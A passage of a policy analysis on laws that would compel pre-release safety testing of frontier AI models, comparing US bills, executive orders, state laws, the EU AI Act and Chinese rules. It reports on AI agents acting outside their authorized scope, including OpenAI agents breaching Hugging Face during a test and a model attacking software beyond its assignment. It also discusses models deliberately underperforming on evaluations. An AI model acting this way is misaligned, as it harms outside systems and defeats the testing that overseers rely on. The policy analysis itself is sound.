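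A capability threshold avoids the main errors of the other two because it covers a cheap model that is good at hacking and leaves out a large harmless one. However, any mistake in the testing now also affects which models the law covers. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, the model escapes the further review that might have exposed the mistake. The order's benchmark also measures only cyber ability, so a model would not be covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen.

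Developers also can't reliably tell in advance whether they are covered, because no one can measure a model's abilities before training it, and in this case the developer can't see the test. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House met its 1 August deadline for the wider review framework but refused to disclose the contents. The framework was still confidential in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies had to say who had taken part. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra.

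Reports about the program's scope are hard to reconcile. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models. But Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

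A published benchmark could show developers how to keep a model's score just below the threshold, and it might reveal which attacks the NSA considers feasible. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government can keep its assessment methods classified but argues that it should publish the level that triggers a review. Export rules have for decades set public limits on encryption strength and hardware performance, so companies can work out their obligations. For AI, De Mooy suggests a public screen based on computation or capability that officials would update over time. Developers would then know that a review was likely even if they couldn't predict its result. A screen based on compute would become outdated in the way described above, so the updates would have to include lowering it.

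### What counts as deployment

A developer usually releases a model in stages, first to its own staff, then to outside testers and selected partners, and finally to the public. The developer often keeps changing the model after that. A law that requires a test "before deployment" has to specify which of these stages counts as deployment.

The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This definition is hard to apply when a developer releases a model to only a few partners. A developer that gives a model to ten banks so that they can look for flaws in their own systems has deployed it, but one that asks the same banks to try the model and report back arguably hasn't, even though the banks may do exactly the same things with it. A developer could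 therefore call its first customers evaluators to delay its duties.

The June executive order avoids this by placing the government's access before the release to trusted partners, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Early access is partly meant to let those partners use the model to protect critical infrastructure, so the government's examination delays that work.

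Changes to a model after its release raise a similar problem. The American AI Security Act, the House bill of November 2026 that would make reviews compulsory, would require a developer to give the NSA access before a model's first release and again before deploying it with substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk. Each review could take 30 days and be extended by another 30. If every monthly update counted as substantial, the developer would be under review almost permanently. If few updates counted, a series of small ones could add up to a much more capable model that no one had reviewed.

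The FRONTIER Act calls a modification substantial if it significantly changes how a model is deployed in a way that "necessitates" a new assessment of catastrophic risk. That is close to circular, since the developer would have to know whether a change is risky to decide whether to assess the risk. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write clearer criteria. The definition's examples are a new fine-tuning option, a new feature and the release of weights. Further training of a model already on sale isn't among them, although another clause of the bill seems to treat fine-tuning as a substantial modification.

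Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for that modification if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A company can check this in advance, but computation is the wrong measure for security, because fine-tuning a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less than a third.

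Attaching a new tool to a model requires no training. Weights that only produce text in one product can browse the internet and run programs in another. If the developer adds the tool, it might count as a "new feature" under the FRONTIER Act, but often a customer adds it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers. A customer that connects a tested model to a power company's control system would therefore not have to test the combination under either law.

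### Open weights

A test after release still has some value for a model offered as a service, which the developer can change or withdraw, but it comes too late once the weights are public. A court can order the developer to delete its copy, but other people, many of them in other countries, will have downloaded their own. Any law that relies on stopping a model later has the same weakness. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down, but a developer can't shut down a model running on someone else's computer.

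The last useful time to test a model is therefore before its weights are published. Testers have to consider what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards, fine-tuning it on dangerous material and connecting it to tools that don't exist yet. The FRONTIER Act sensibly lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a developer that had tested a model as a service would probably have to assess it again before publishing the weights.

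A missed review deadline also matters more for open weights. The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy its model if the government failed to finish the review in time, MeriTalk reports. The government could still complete its review of a model offered as a service and ask for changes, but it could not recall a dangerous model whose weights had been released. A legislator could keep the deadline for services and require a finished review before any release of weights.

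### Internal use

A law that applies only from release doesn't cover the months in which only the developer has the model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a period. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, but the bill would probably not have covered it. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", while the breach began inside a test with an unreleased model.

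Internal use carries other risks. A thief who copies the weights at this stage gets a model that no outside body has examined. Developers also use new models to help build the next ones, so a flaw in one model could affect its successor before anyone outside the company has seen either.

California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. This is only a duty to report. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require large developers to explain how they use risk assessments to decide whether to use a model internally, even though the bill doesn't count internal use as "deployment". The American AI Security Act's reviews come before release.

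The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Jacobs' office, 2026), and there was a discussion draft by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that under the draft, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. It also reports that Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, which could be longer than several models stay in use.

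On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments even earlier, before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. An assessment before training has to rely on forecasts because there is no finished model to test, so it can address the security of the weights and containment plans much better than the model's abilities.

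It is hard to say when internal use begins. Developers run partly trained models throughout training to check their progress, and a security test is itself a use of the model, sometimes a dangerous one. A law therefore can't forbid all use before the first test. It could allow tests in a sealed environment and require a review before staff use the model for ordinary work or give it access to company systems. Someone would then have to check that the company was following these limits, which is easier for evaluators inside the company than for an agency that waits for a report.

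## How the law makes testing compulsory

A law must specify not only which models it covers and when, but also how it will make someone test them. In the weakest design, a government asks for access to a model and the developer can refuse. A stronger law makes the developer publish how it tests its models and what it found. Others require an outside audit, or give a government agency a fixed number of days to examine a model before release. A still stronger law lets officials block a model they judge dangerous. The strongest design is licensing, under which nobody may release a model until an authority approves it.

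Blocking and licensing differ most when officials do nothing, because the developer can then sell its model under a blocking system but not under a licensing system. The choice therefore decides whether the public or the developer suffers when the government is slow. Many legal instruments combine several designs and place heavier duties on bigger companies.

### Voluntary access

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 is among the weaker measures. It set up voluntary government access to models and ruled out mandatory licensing, so a developer that refuses access faces no penalty. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the developer may still be at a disadvantage when seeking government contracts, early access to federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the "trusted partners" who get new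 models first.

When the framework for that access was finished in August, a White House official said talks on next steps were under way (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. That accord is voluntary too (AP, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). The White House's superintelligence task force, the SI Force, has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. Because no statute backs the accord, it is hard to see what legal penalty a company would face for missing that date.

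Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called the June order a step in the right direction but said its voluntary nature "lacks real teeth" (Rep. Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

### Tests that the developer publishes

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. Its report on each new model, due by the release, must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer describes in its framework how it will assess its models, since the statute doesn't list any tests. If it doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, works in much the same way, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later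 ones.

The federal FRONTIER Act uses the same method for its lowest tier. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan therefore split the draft into 11 bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into the FRONTIER Act (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

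The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. The report would have to include each catastrophic risk assessment the developer made under its framework, with the results. But only a "large" developer would need a framework. A smaller company that had trained a frontier model could apparently comply with a report containing no test results, because without a framework it would have no such assessments to include.

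A larger company has more to do, but it still largely sets its own test, choosing what level of ability it considers dangerous and how to measure it. The bill limits this freedom by directing a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, to write minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. Those regulations would probably matter more than anything in the bill, because they would determine whether a framework can consist of a few easy benchmarks.

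Outsiders also get little time to react, because a developer can publish its report and release the model on the same morning. If the developer first supplies the model confidentially for security reasons, it can delay publication as long as the Under Secretary has the report by the time the model is supplied.

### Auditors and who pays them

Illinois went further than California in 2026 by passing SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). An audit can answer two different questions, and the July text of the FRONTIER Act has a separate system for each.

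A *compliance audit* checks whether a developer has followed its own framework. Every large developer would need one each year. Suppose a framework promises ten attempts at a simulated network attack for every new model. The auditor would check that the ten attempts took place and that the company acted on the results as promised. The company would pass even if ten attempts were too few to show that a model can't complete the attack.

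In an *adequacy assessment*, an independent verification organization (IVO), a company licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. It could object, for example, that ten attempts were too few. Only "very large" developers would need an assessment. The IVO would have to report to the government and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. Developers wouldn't have to wait for the report before releasing a model, so a model could be on sale for months before the IVO reported on it.

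The bill would have an IVO treat risk mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Even a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a $100 billion disaster could pass if its developer expected $50 billion in benefits, because the expected cost of the disaster would be $10 billion. The definition offers little support to an IVO that puts avoiding disasters ahead of expected value.

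In both systems the developer hires and pays the people who judge it. The July text has rules against conflicts of interest. The compliance auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding and check its own staff for conflicts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent.

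None of this removes the ordinary commercial pressure on an auditor to keep a client. Few companies are big enough to count as very large developers, so losing one customer could ruin an IVO. The bill counters this pressure mainly with the threat of losing the license. The Under Secretary must revoke the license if models that the IVO verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO shows that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't carry out. That gives an IVO good reason to record every problem it sees. The threat is weaker where failures are rare, because a lenient IVO could operate for years before a failure exposed it. A law could reduce the pressure by having the government assign the auditors and pay them from a common fee.

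Supporters and critics disagree about whether private auditors can do the job. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action argues that it is riskier not to rely on IVOs. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, replies that the rules are "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Gottheimer accepts that outside testers can help developers but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. The lack of clearances is a problem for cyber and weapons tests, since the government's own benchmark of cyber ability is classified.

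### A government review against the clock

Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The Commerce Department would set by regulation which models the bill covers, and the NSA would examine those models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that the NSA would have full access and a 30-day review period, which it could extend only once.

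Suppose a developer finishes a covered model and submits it on 1 March. It gives the NSA access to the model, along with information about the model's training, the company's own safety tests and its deployment plans. The first deadline is 31 March.

Tests that already exist can fit into that time. A dozen runs as long as GPT-6 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range would take about 21 days one after another, or less than two days in parallel. Reading the records takes longer, because the testers have to work out whether the model failed for lack of ability or because of a fault in the set-up. The NSA specialises in codes and computer networks, so it would presumably need other agencies for the biology tests. If the testers find a way round the model's safeguards and the NSA uses its extension, the deadline moves to 30 April.

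On 20 April the NSA finishes and recommends a stronger filter. Deployment generally depends on implementing the recommendations, so the developer adds the filter and releases the model in early May. If it had to retrain the model instead, the Commerce Department would need to specify in its regulations whether retraining counts as a substantial modification. If it does, following the NSA's recommendation would trigger a new review of up to 60 days.

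But if the NSA hasn't finished by the end of 30 April, the bill lets the developer release the model on 1 May with no changes, even if the testers have already seen something alarming. This rule protects companies from indefinite delay and gives the NSA a strong reason to finish, but it also rewards developers for answering the NSA's questions slowly. Congress could fix this by starting the clock only when the submission is complete and pausing it while the NSA waits for an answer.

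### Powers to block

After a missed deadline, the government would need another way to stop the model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use and release. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out the procedure.

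The Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. If both bills were law and the Secretary acted on 1 May, the provisional order would run to 15 June, and a final order issued on 15 June would run to 13 September. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington.

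Both time limits favor the developer, because restrictions lapse unless officials keep making the case for them. The legal test is also demanding. The risk must be present or impending and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that could help an expert attacker might not qualify if its filters had worked so far. The emergency order would also be the only way any federal body could restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which could rule out using export law to do so.

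The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down or slow their AI systems, so that they could comply if the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to do so. According to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, the department could use this power on models that the government considers too dangerous. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a narrower power to act when systems cause certain catastrophic incidents, which would mean officials had to wait for harm before acting.

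*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of models it judges unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The bill would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests.

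The European Union already has a power of this kind. Its AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and to document the results. The provider must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation, appoint outside experts and require access to a model through its interface or source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

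Companies don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model in Europe. Most providers show compliance through the Code of Practice of July 2025, a voluntary document that turns the Act's general duties into specific steps. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model by the time the model goes on the market, and normally to bring in independent evaluators. Companies that don't sign still have the legal duties and must show another way of meeting them.

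### Licensing and its near relatives

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, comes close to licensing. It would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy and forbid anyone to deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they take part. Developers would have to supply their code, weights and training data on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. A developer that cooperated fully would not break the ban, even if its model got terrible results.

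Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would close that gap by requiring approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The June order expressly disclaims licensing, so their description does not match the legal position, though it may be a fair account of how officials and companies deal with each other in practice.

The MONITOR Act is one of three similar bills, along with the SAFE AI Act from Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer and a version of the FRONTIER Act that Trahan has revised. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a separate plan, also called the SAFE AI Act, for NIST to lead the testing and verification of models.

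Trahan's revision also changes how the bill treats state laws. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, and her office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The June draft would have gone further and overridden most state laws on how companies build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but "net-negative as written" because it would override those laws. None of the three current bills would override a stronger state law.

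Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes beyond licensing. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists, so a developer could not get approval by passing tests.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Obernolte hopes to pass the summer bill before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Bills that don't pass by then lapse, and their sponsors have to introduce them again. In the new Congress, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump can still veto the bills they pass.

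China already requires approval in practice, but mostly to address risks other than dangerous abilities. Under rules in force since August 2023, a provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register before offering the service to the public. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks to test for, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of personal rights. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of ordinary questions. A model that gives acceptable answers and avoids forbidden subjects could pass even if it were able to break into a network.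 China's system shows that a government can make companies test before launch, but it provides little evidence of how well a licensing system for dangerous abilities would work.

### The designs compared

The table omits the Senate negotiators' draft because no text has been published. "Unclear" marks a term that can't be determined from the available accounts of an instrument.

| Design | Instrument | Covered models | Tester | Deadline | If the deadline passes | Penalty |
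|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Executive Order 14409 (operating) | Those above a classified cyber benchmark | Government | Up to 30 days | Developer may release | None |
| Published self-testing | California SB 53 (in force) | Over 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties for large companies | Developer | Report due by release | State can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Published self-testing | New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Developer | Report due by release | State can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
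| Independent audit | Illinois SB 315 (passed) | Frontier models | Outside auditor | Yearly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Independent audit | FRONTIER Act, July text | Over 10²⁶ operations, large developers | Auditor; licensed IVO for the largest | Yearly; every six months for IVOs | Government can sue | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Government review | American AI Security Act (bill) | Commerce Department to decide | NSA | 30 days, plus 30 | Developer may release | Unclear |
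| Power to block | FRONTIER Act emergency order, July text | Any frontier model posing imminent catastrophic risk | No set tester; Secretary of Commerce decides | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Order lapses | Up to $10 million per violation per day; criminal if willful |
| Power to block | EU AI Act (in force) | Over 10²⁵ operations, or designated | Developer; Commission can also test | No fixed review period | Release doesn't wait | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
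| Near-licensing | AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Over 10²⁶ operations | Department of Energy | None fixed | No release without taking part | At least $1 million a day |
| Licensing | MONITOR Act (bill) | Advanced models | Commerce regulator | Unclear | No release without approval | Unclear |
| Licensing | Chinese rules (in force) | Public generative services | Provider, then regulator | Before launch | No lawful launch | Suspension of service, among others |

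### How officials would find out

A developer knows better than anyone else whether it has skipped a test or run it badly. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives auditors and IVOs access to the records, staff and systems that they reasonably need. A developer may require an auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. This protects secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to prove a finding that the developer disputes. Restrictions on an IVO must be narrowly tailored, and the IVO's report must describe any material limit on what it could see.

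The bill is less clear about what the government would see. One clause gives the Under Secretary a redacted copy of the compliance audit, while another requires developers to send the Under Secretary the full version of anything they publish with redactions. Unless Congress reconciles the two clauses, a company could argue that the Under Secretary is entitled only to the redacted audit.

Resident examiners would see more than an auditor who visits once a year. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks, and the SAFE AI Act draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Dario Amodei has proposed a private version, in which outside evaluators get "ongoing, employee-like access" to each frontier company. Anthropic's plan includes desks, access badges and company laptops, New Jersey 101.5 reports, and OpenAI quickly made a similar commitment.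 An on-site evaluator can notice that staff have started using a model before its review, which would not appear in any document sent to Washington. The usual worry is that resident examiners come to see things as their hosts do, a risk agencies can reduce by rotating them. A company can also end a private arrangement when the evaluators become inconvenient, unless a law or contract prevents it.

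Employees are another source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including employees, report a critical safety incident to the government in confidence. But the summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no protection from dismissal in any of the bill's nine sections. Confidentiality alone may not hide the identity of someone who reports a skipped test, because often only a few people knew about it.

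The July text would also require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for ordinary cases. The federal list of incidents includes theft of model weights and loss of control of a model. The list exempts deceptive behavior that a test was designed to bring out, but not loss of control during a test, so the July breach of Hugging Face would probably have been reportable.

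The effect of a fine depends on the company's revenue. A fine of $1 million a day would badly hurt a company that only just met the FRONTIER Act's revenue figure for a very large developer ($5 billion over three years), because it would take in about $4.6 million a day. A company earning $40 billion a year takes in about $110 million a day, so the same fine for one violation would be less than 1% of its revenue. For that company, the European maximum of 3% of turnover would be $1.2 billion. The AI Kill Switch Act's ceiling of $20 million a day, reported by Politico and reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, would be large even for the richest developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the federal attorney general, or a state attorney general who has opted in, could also ask a court for an injunction requiring a company to run the test, even if it could afford the fine.

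## The case for compulsory testing and the objections to it

Fines and court orders need a strong justification, because the leading developers already test their models without them. The argument for compulsory testing has five premises:

1. Some models could cause severe harm once released.
2. Tests can detect the danger in time to prevent it.
3. Developers won't reliably run the tests, or act on the results, unless the law obliges them to.
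4. A public body can do things that developers and private testers can't.
5. The harm averted is greater than the cost.

Someone who accepts the first two can still prefer voluntary testing. The case for compulsion holds only if developers are unreliable without it, and the case for government reviewers only if they offer something hired auditors lack.

### Whether models are dangerous and tests can show it

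The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the model found vulnerabilities in all operating systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. *A Model Too Powerful to Release* (Forrest, 2026) quotes a technology executive as saying that AI had "crossed a threshold" that made protecting critical infrastructure more urgent. Both claims come from Anthropic, which benefits if its model looks powerful, but AISI found independently that the model could take over a simulated company network. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons, since the randomised trial of mid-2025 models found no clear benefit to novices.

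A new model adds danger only if people can do something with it that they couldn't do with existing ones. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes that the government shut down public access to Mythos over a vulnerability that Anthropic claimed was common across many openly available models. If Anthropic was right, closing off one model achieved little. Testers could therefore compare each new model with those already available. But that baseline would rise with every release, so a series of small increases in danger could pass without anyone objecting.

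Tests can reveal at least some dangers in time. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI learned that the model would sometimes attack software outside its assignment. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, objects that developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations (confident false statements), so a government program could hardly certify such a model as safe, and a certificate would give false comfort. This is a good argument against official certification but a weaker one against compulsory testing, which is useful if it catches some dangers early and nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

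A harder problem, raised in Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, is that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into a measurement involves value judgments and is sometimes not technically feasible. Testers can count the steps a model completes in a simulated network attack, but they have no measure as good for many other dangers. If a law required tests for all of them, some of the results would mean very little.

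### The record of voluntary commitments

The best evidence against compulsion is that developers have agreed to testing without it. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have given American government testers access to models before release, and many other leading laboratories agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. It cites a proposal from Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Kevin Frazier, under which companies would agree to share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. In *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, thezvi writes that companies also cooperate with AISI because they find its reviews useful.

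Developers have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on security grounds and gave access to roughly 50 companies, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. This was a serious step, because giving up a planned launch is expensive. OpenAI ran the right kind of test and acted on the bad result, which is all a testing law would require.

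But one case can't show that developers reliably behave this way. OpenAI shelved the model two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, while Congress was discussing binding rules, and it might have acted differently with fewer people watching. California law also required OpenAI to follow its own published safety framework, so the decision may not have been entirely voluntary. And if OpenAI had released the model anyway, outsiders might have learned little about the test, so the cases that become public will tend to be those in which a company did the right thing.

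Companies can also withdraw their promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Competition can produce this result even among companies that care about safety. Suppose a month of extra testing costs a company $100 million if its rivals also wait, but $500 million if they release first and take its customers. A company that values the added safety at $300 million will wait if its rivals wait and release if they don't. Every company may then release early, even though each would prefer that all waited. A law that imposes the same delay on every company solves this problem, at least among those it can reach.

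Companies have also changed what they ask of government as the politics have changed. Axios (2025) reported in March 2025 that the top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and for beating China. By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for regulation again. The White House accord of that month also leaves companies free to change their minds. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the signatories agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An independent board committee at each company is to meet by the same day to review compliance, but the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting.

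Developers, then, often test their models and sometimes hold back, but they can stop doing either when the disadvantages become too great. That is enough to support the premise, which doesn't depend on developers being reckless.

### What a public body adds

An intelligence agency may know how hostile states attack networks and which systems they are targeting, and it can test a model against those methods without publishing them. It can also compare models from rival companies that would not show each other their results. Unlike an auditor, it doesn't depend on the developer for fees.

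The government may also lack enough skilled people to do the testing. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the cyber insurer Cowbell, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models on its own. He suggested a public-private body funded by the laboratories and backed by regulatory authority. Stanford HAI recommends incident reporting and private audits under government oversight, partly because they wouldn't require a drastic increase in the government's capacity. Among the late-2026 bills, the SAFE AI Act draft would have government staff test models, while the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations, as Hashim and colleagues point out.

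Classified knowledge is a reason to have government testers, but it does not by itself justify forcing companies to use them, since many already do so voluntarily. Compulsion matters when a company refuses testing or hands over a model too late for anyone to examine it properly.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

A simple formula shows what people would have to agree on. Let *p* be the chance that a model would cause a disaster if its developer released it as planned, and *H* the damage. Let *d* be the chance that a compulsory review would prevent the disaster when the developer's own testing would not have. The review is worth its cost *C* if

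*p* × *d* × *H* > *C*

If a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, a review with a 20% chance of preventing it has an expected benefit of $20 million per model, which would pay for a serious review. If the chance of disaster is one in 100,000, the benefit falls to $200,000, which would barely pay for one tester. The cost, *C*, also has to include whatever society loses while it waits for the model.

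Nobody has a good estimate of *p*. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that Evan Hubinger, another scientist at Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade. These are personal judgments about the whole course of the technology, so they can't be used as estimates of the risk of releasing one model. The value of *d* is also uncertain, and it shrinks as developers' voluntary testing improves, because a law would then add less.

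### Regulating the model or its use

A common objection to testing models is that harm depends mostly on how people use them. A security engineer and a thief may ask the same model to find the same flaw, and testing the model can't show which of them is asking. On this view, governments should punish hackers and guard the places where harm occurs, such as laboratories that sell synthetic DNA.

Laws on use are necessary, but they do little against an attacker who is anonymous or abroad. They also do not fit cases where no user chose the harm. For example, nobody at OpenAI asked the agents to break into Hugging Face. Test results would also help governments decide which uses need safeguards.

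The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related case against licensing in June 2023, in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers can ignore the requirement. Governments could look for them by monitoring data centers, but the surveillance would have to become harsher as training got cheaper. They estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had taken fewer than 400 chips for two months and cost under $1 million. In their view, licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years at most.

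A delay of a few years could be valuable if defenders used it to repair software. A testing law can be useful even if it doesn't catch criminals, because it mainly targets large companies that would mostly comply. Controls on chips are meant for those who would not comply.

Opponents also argue that licensing would concentrate AI in a few companies. This is somewhat at odds with the claim that nobody could enforce it, because a rule too weak to keep anyone out wouldn't protect incumbents much. Both could be true if small law-abiding companies gave up while criminals carried on. Exempting small companies, as several of the bills do, reduces the risk of concentration.

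### Delay and competition

A model that finds software flaws for attackers also finds them for people who want to fix them, so every month of review leaves some systems open to attack. In spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120, Platformer reports. If the plan would have let 70 more companies repair their software, the caution did harm. The harm is greater if rivals are close behind, and Anthropic warned that others could field comparable models within a year, possibly without safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

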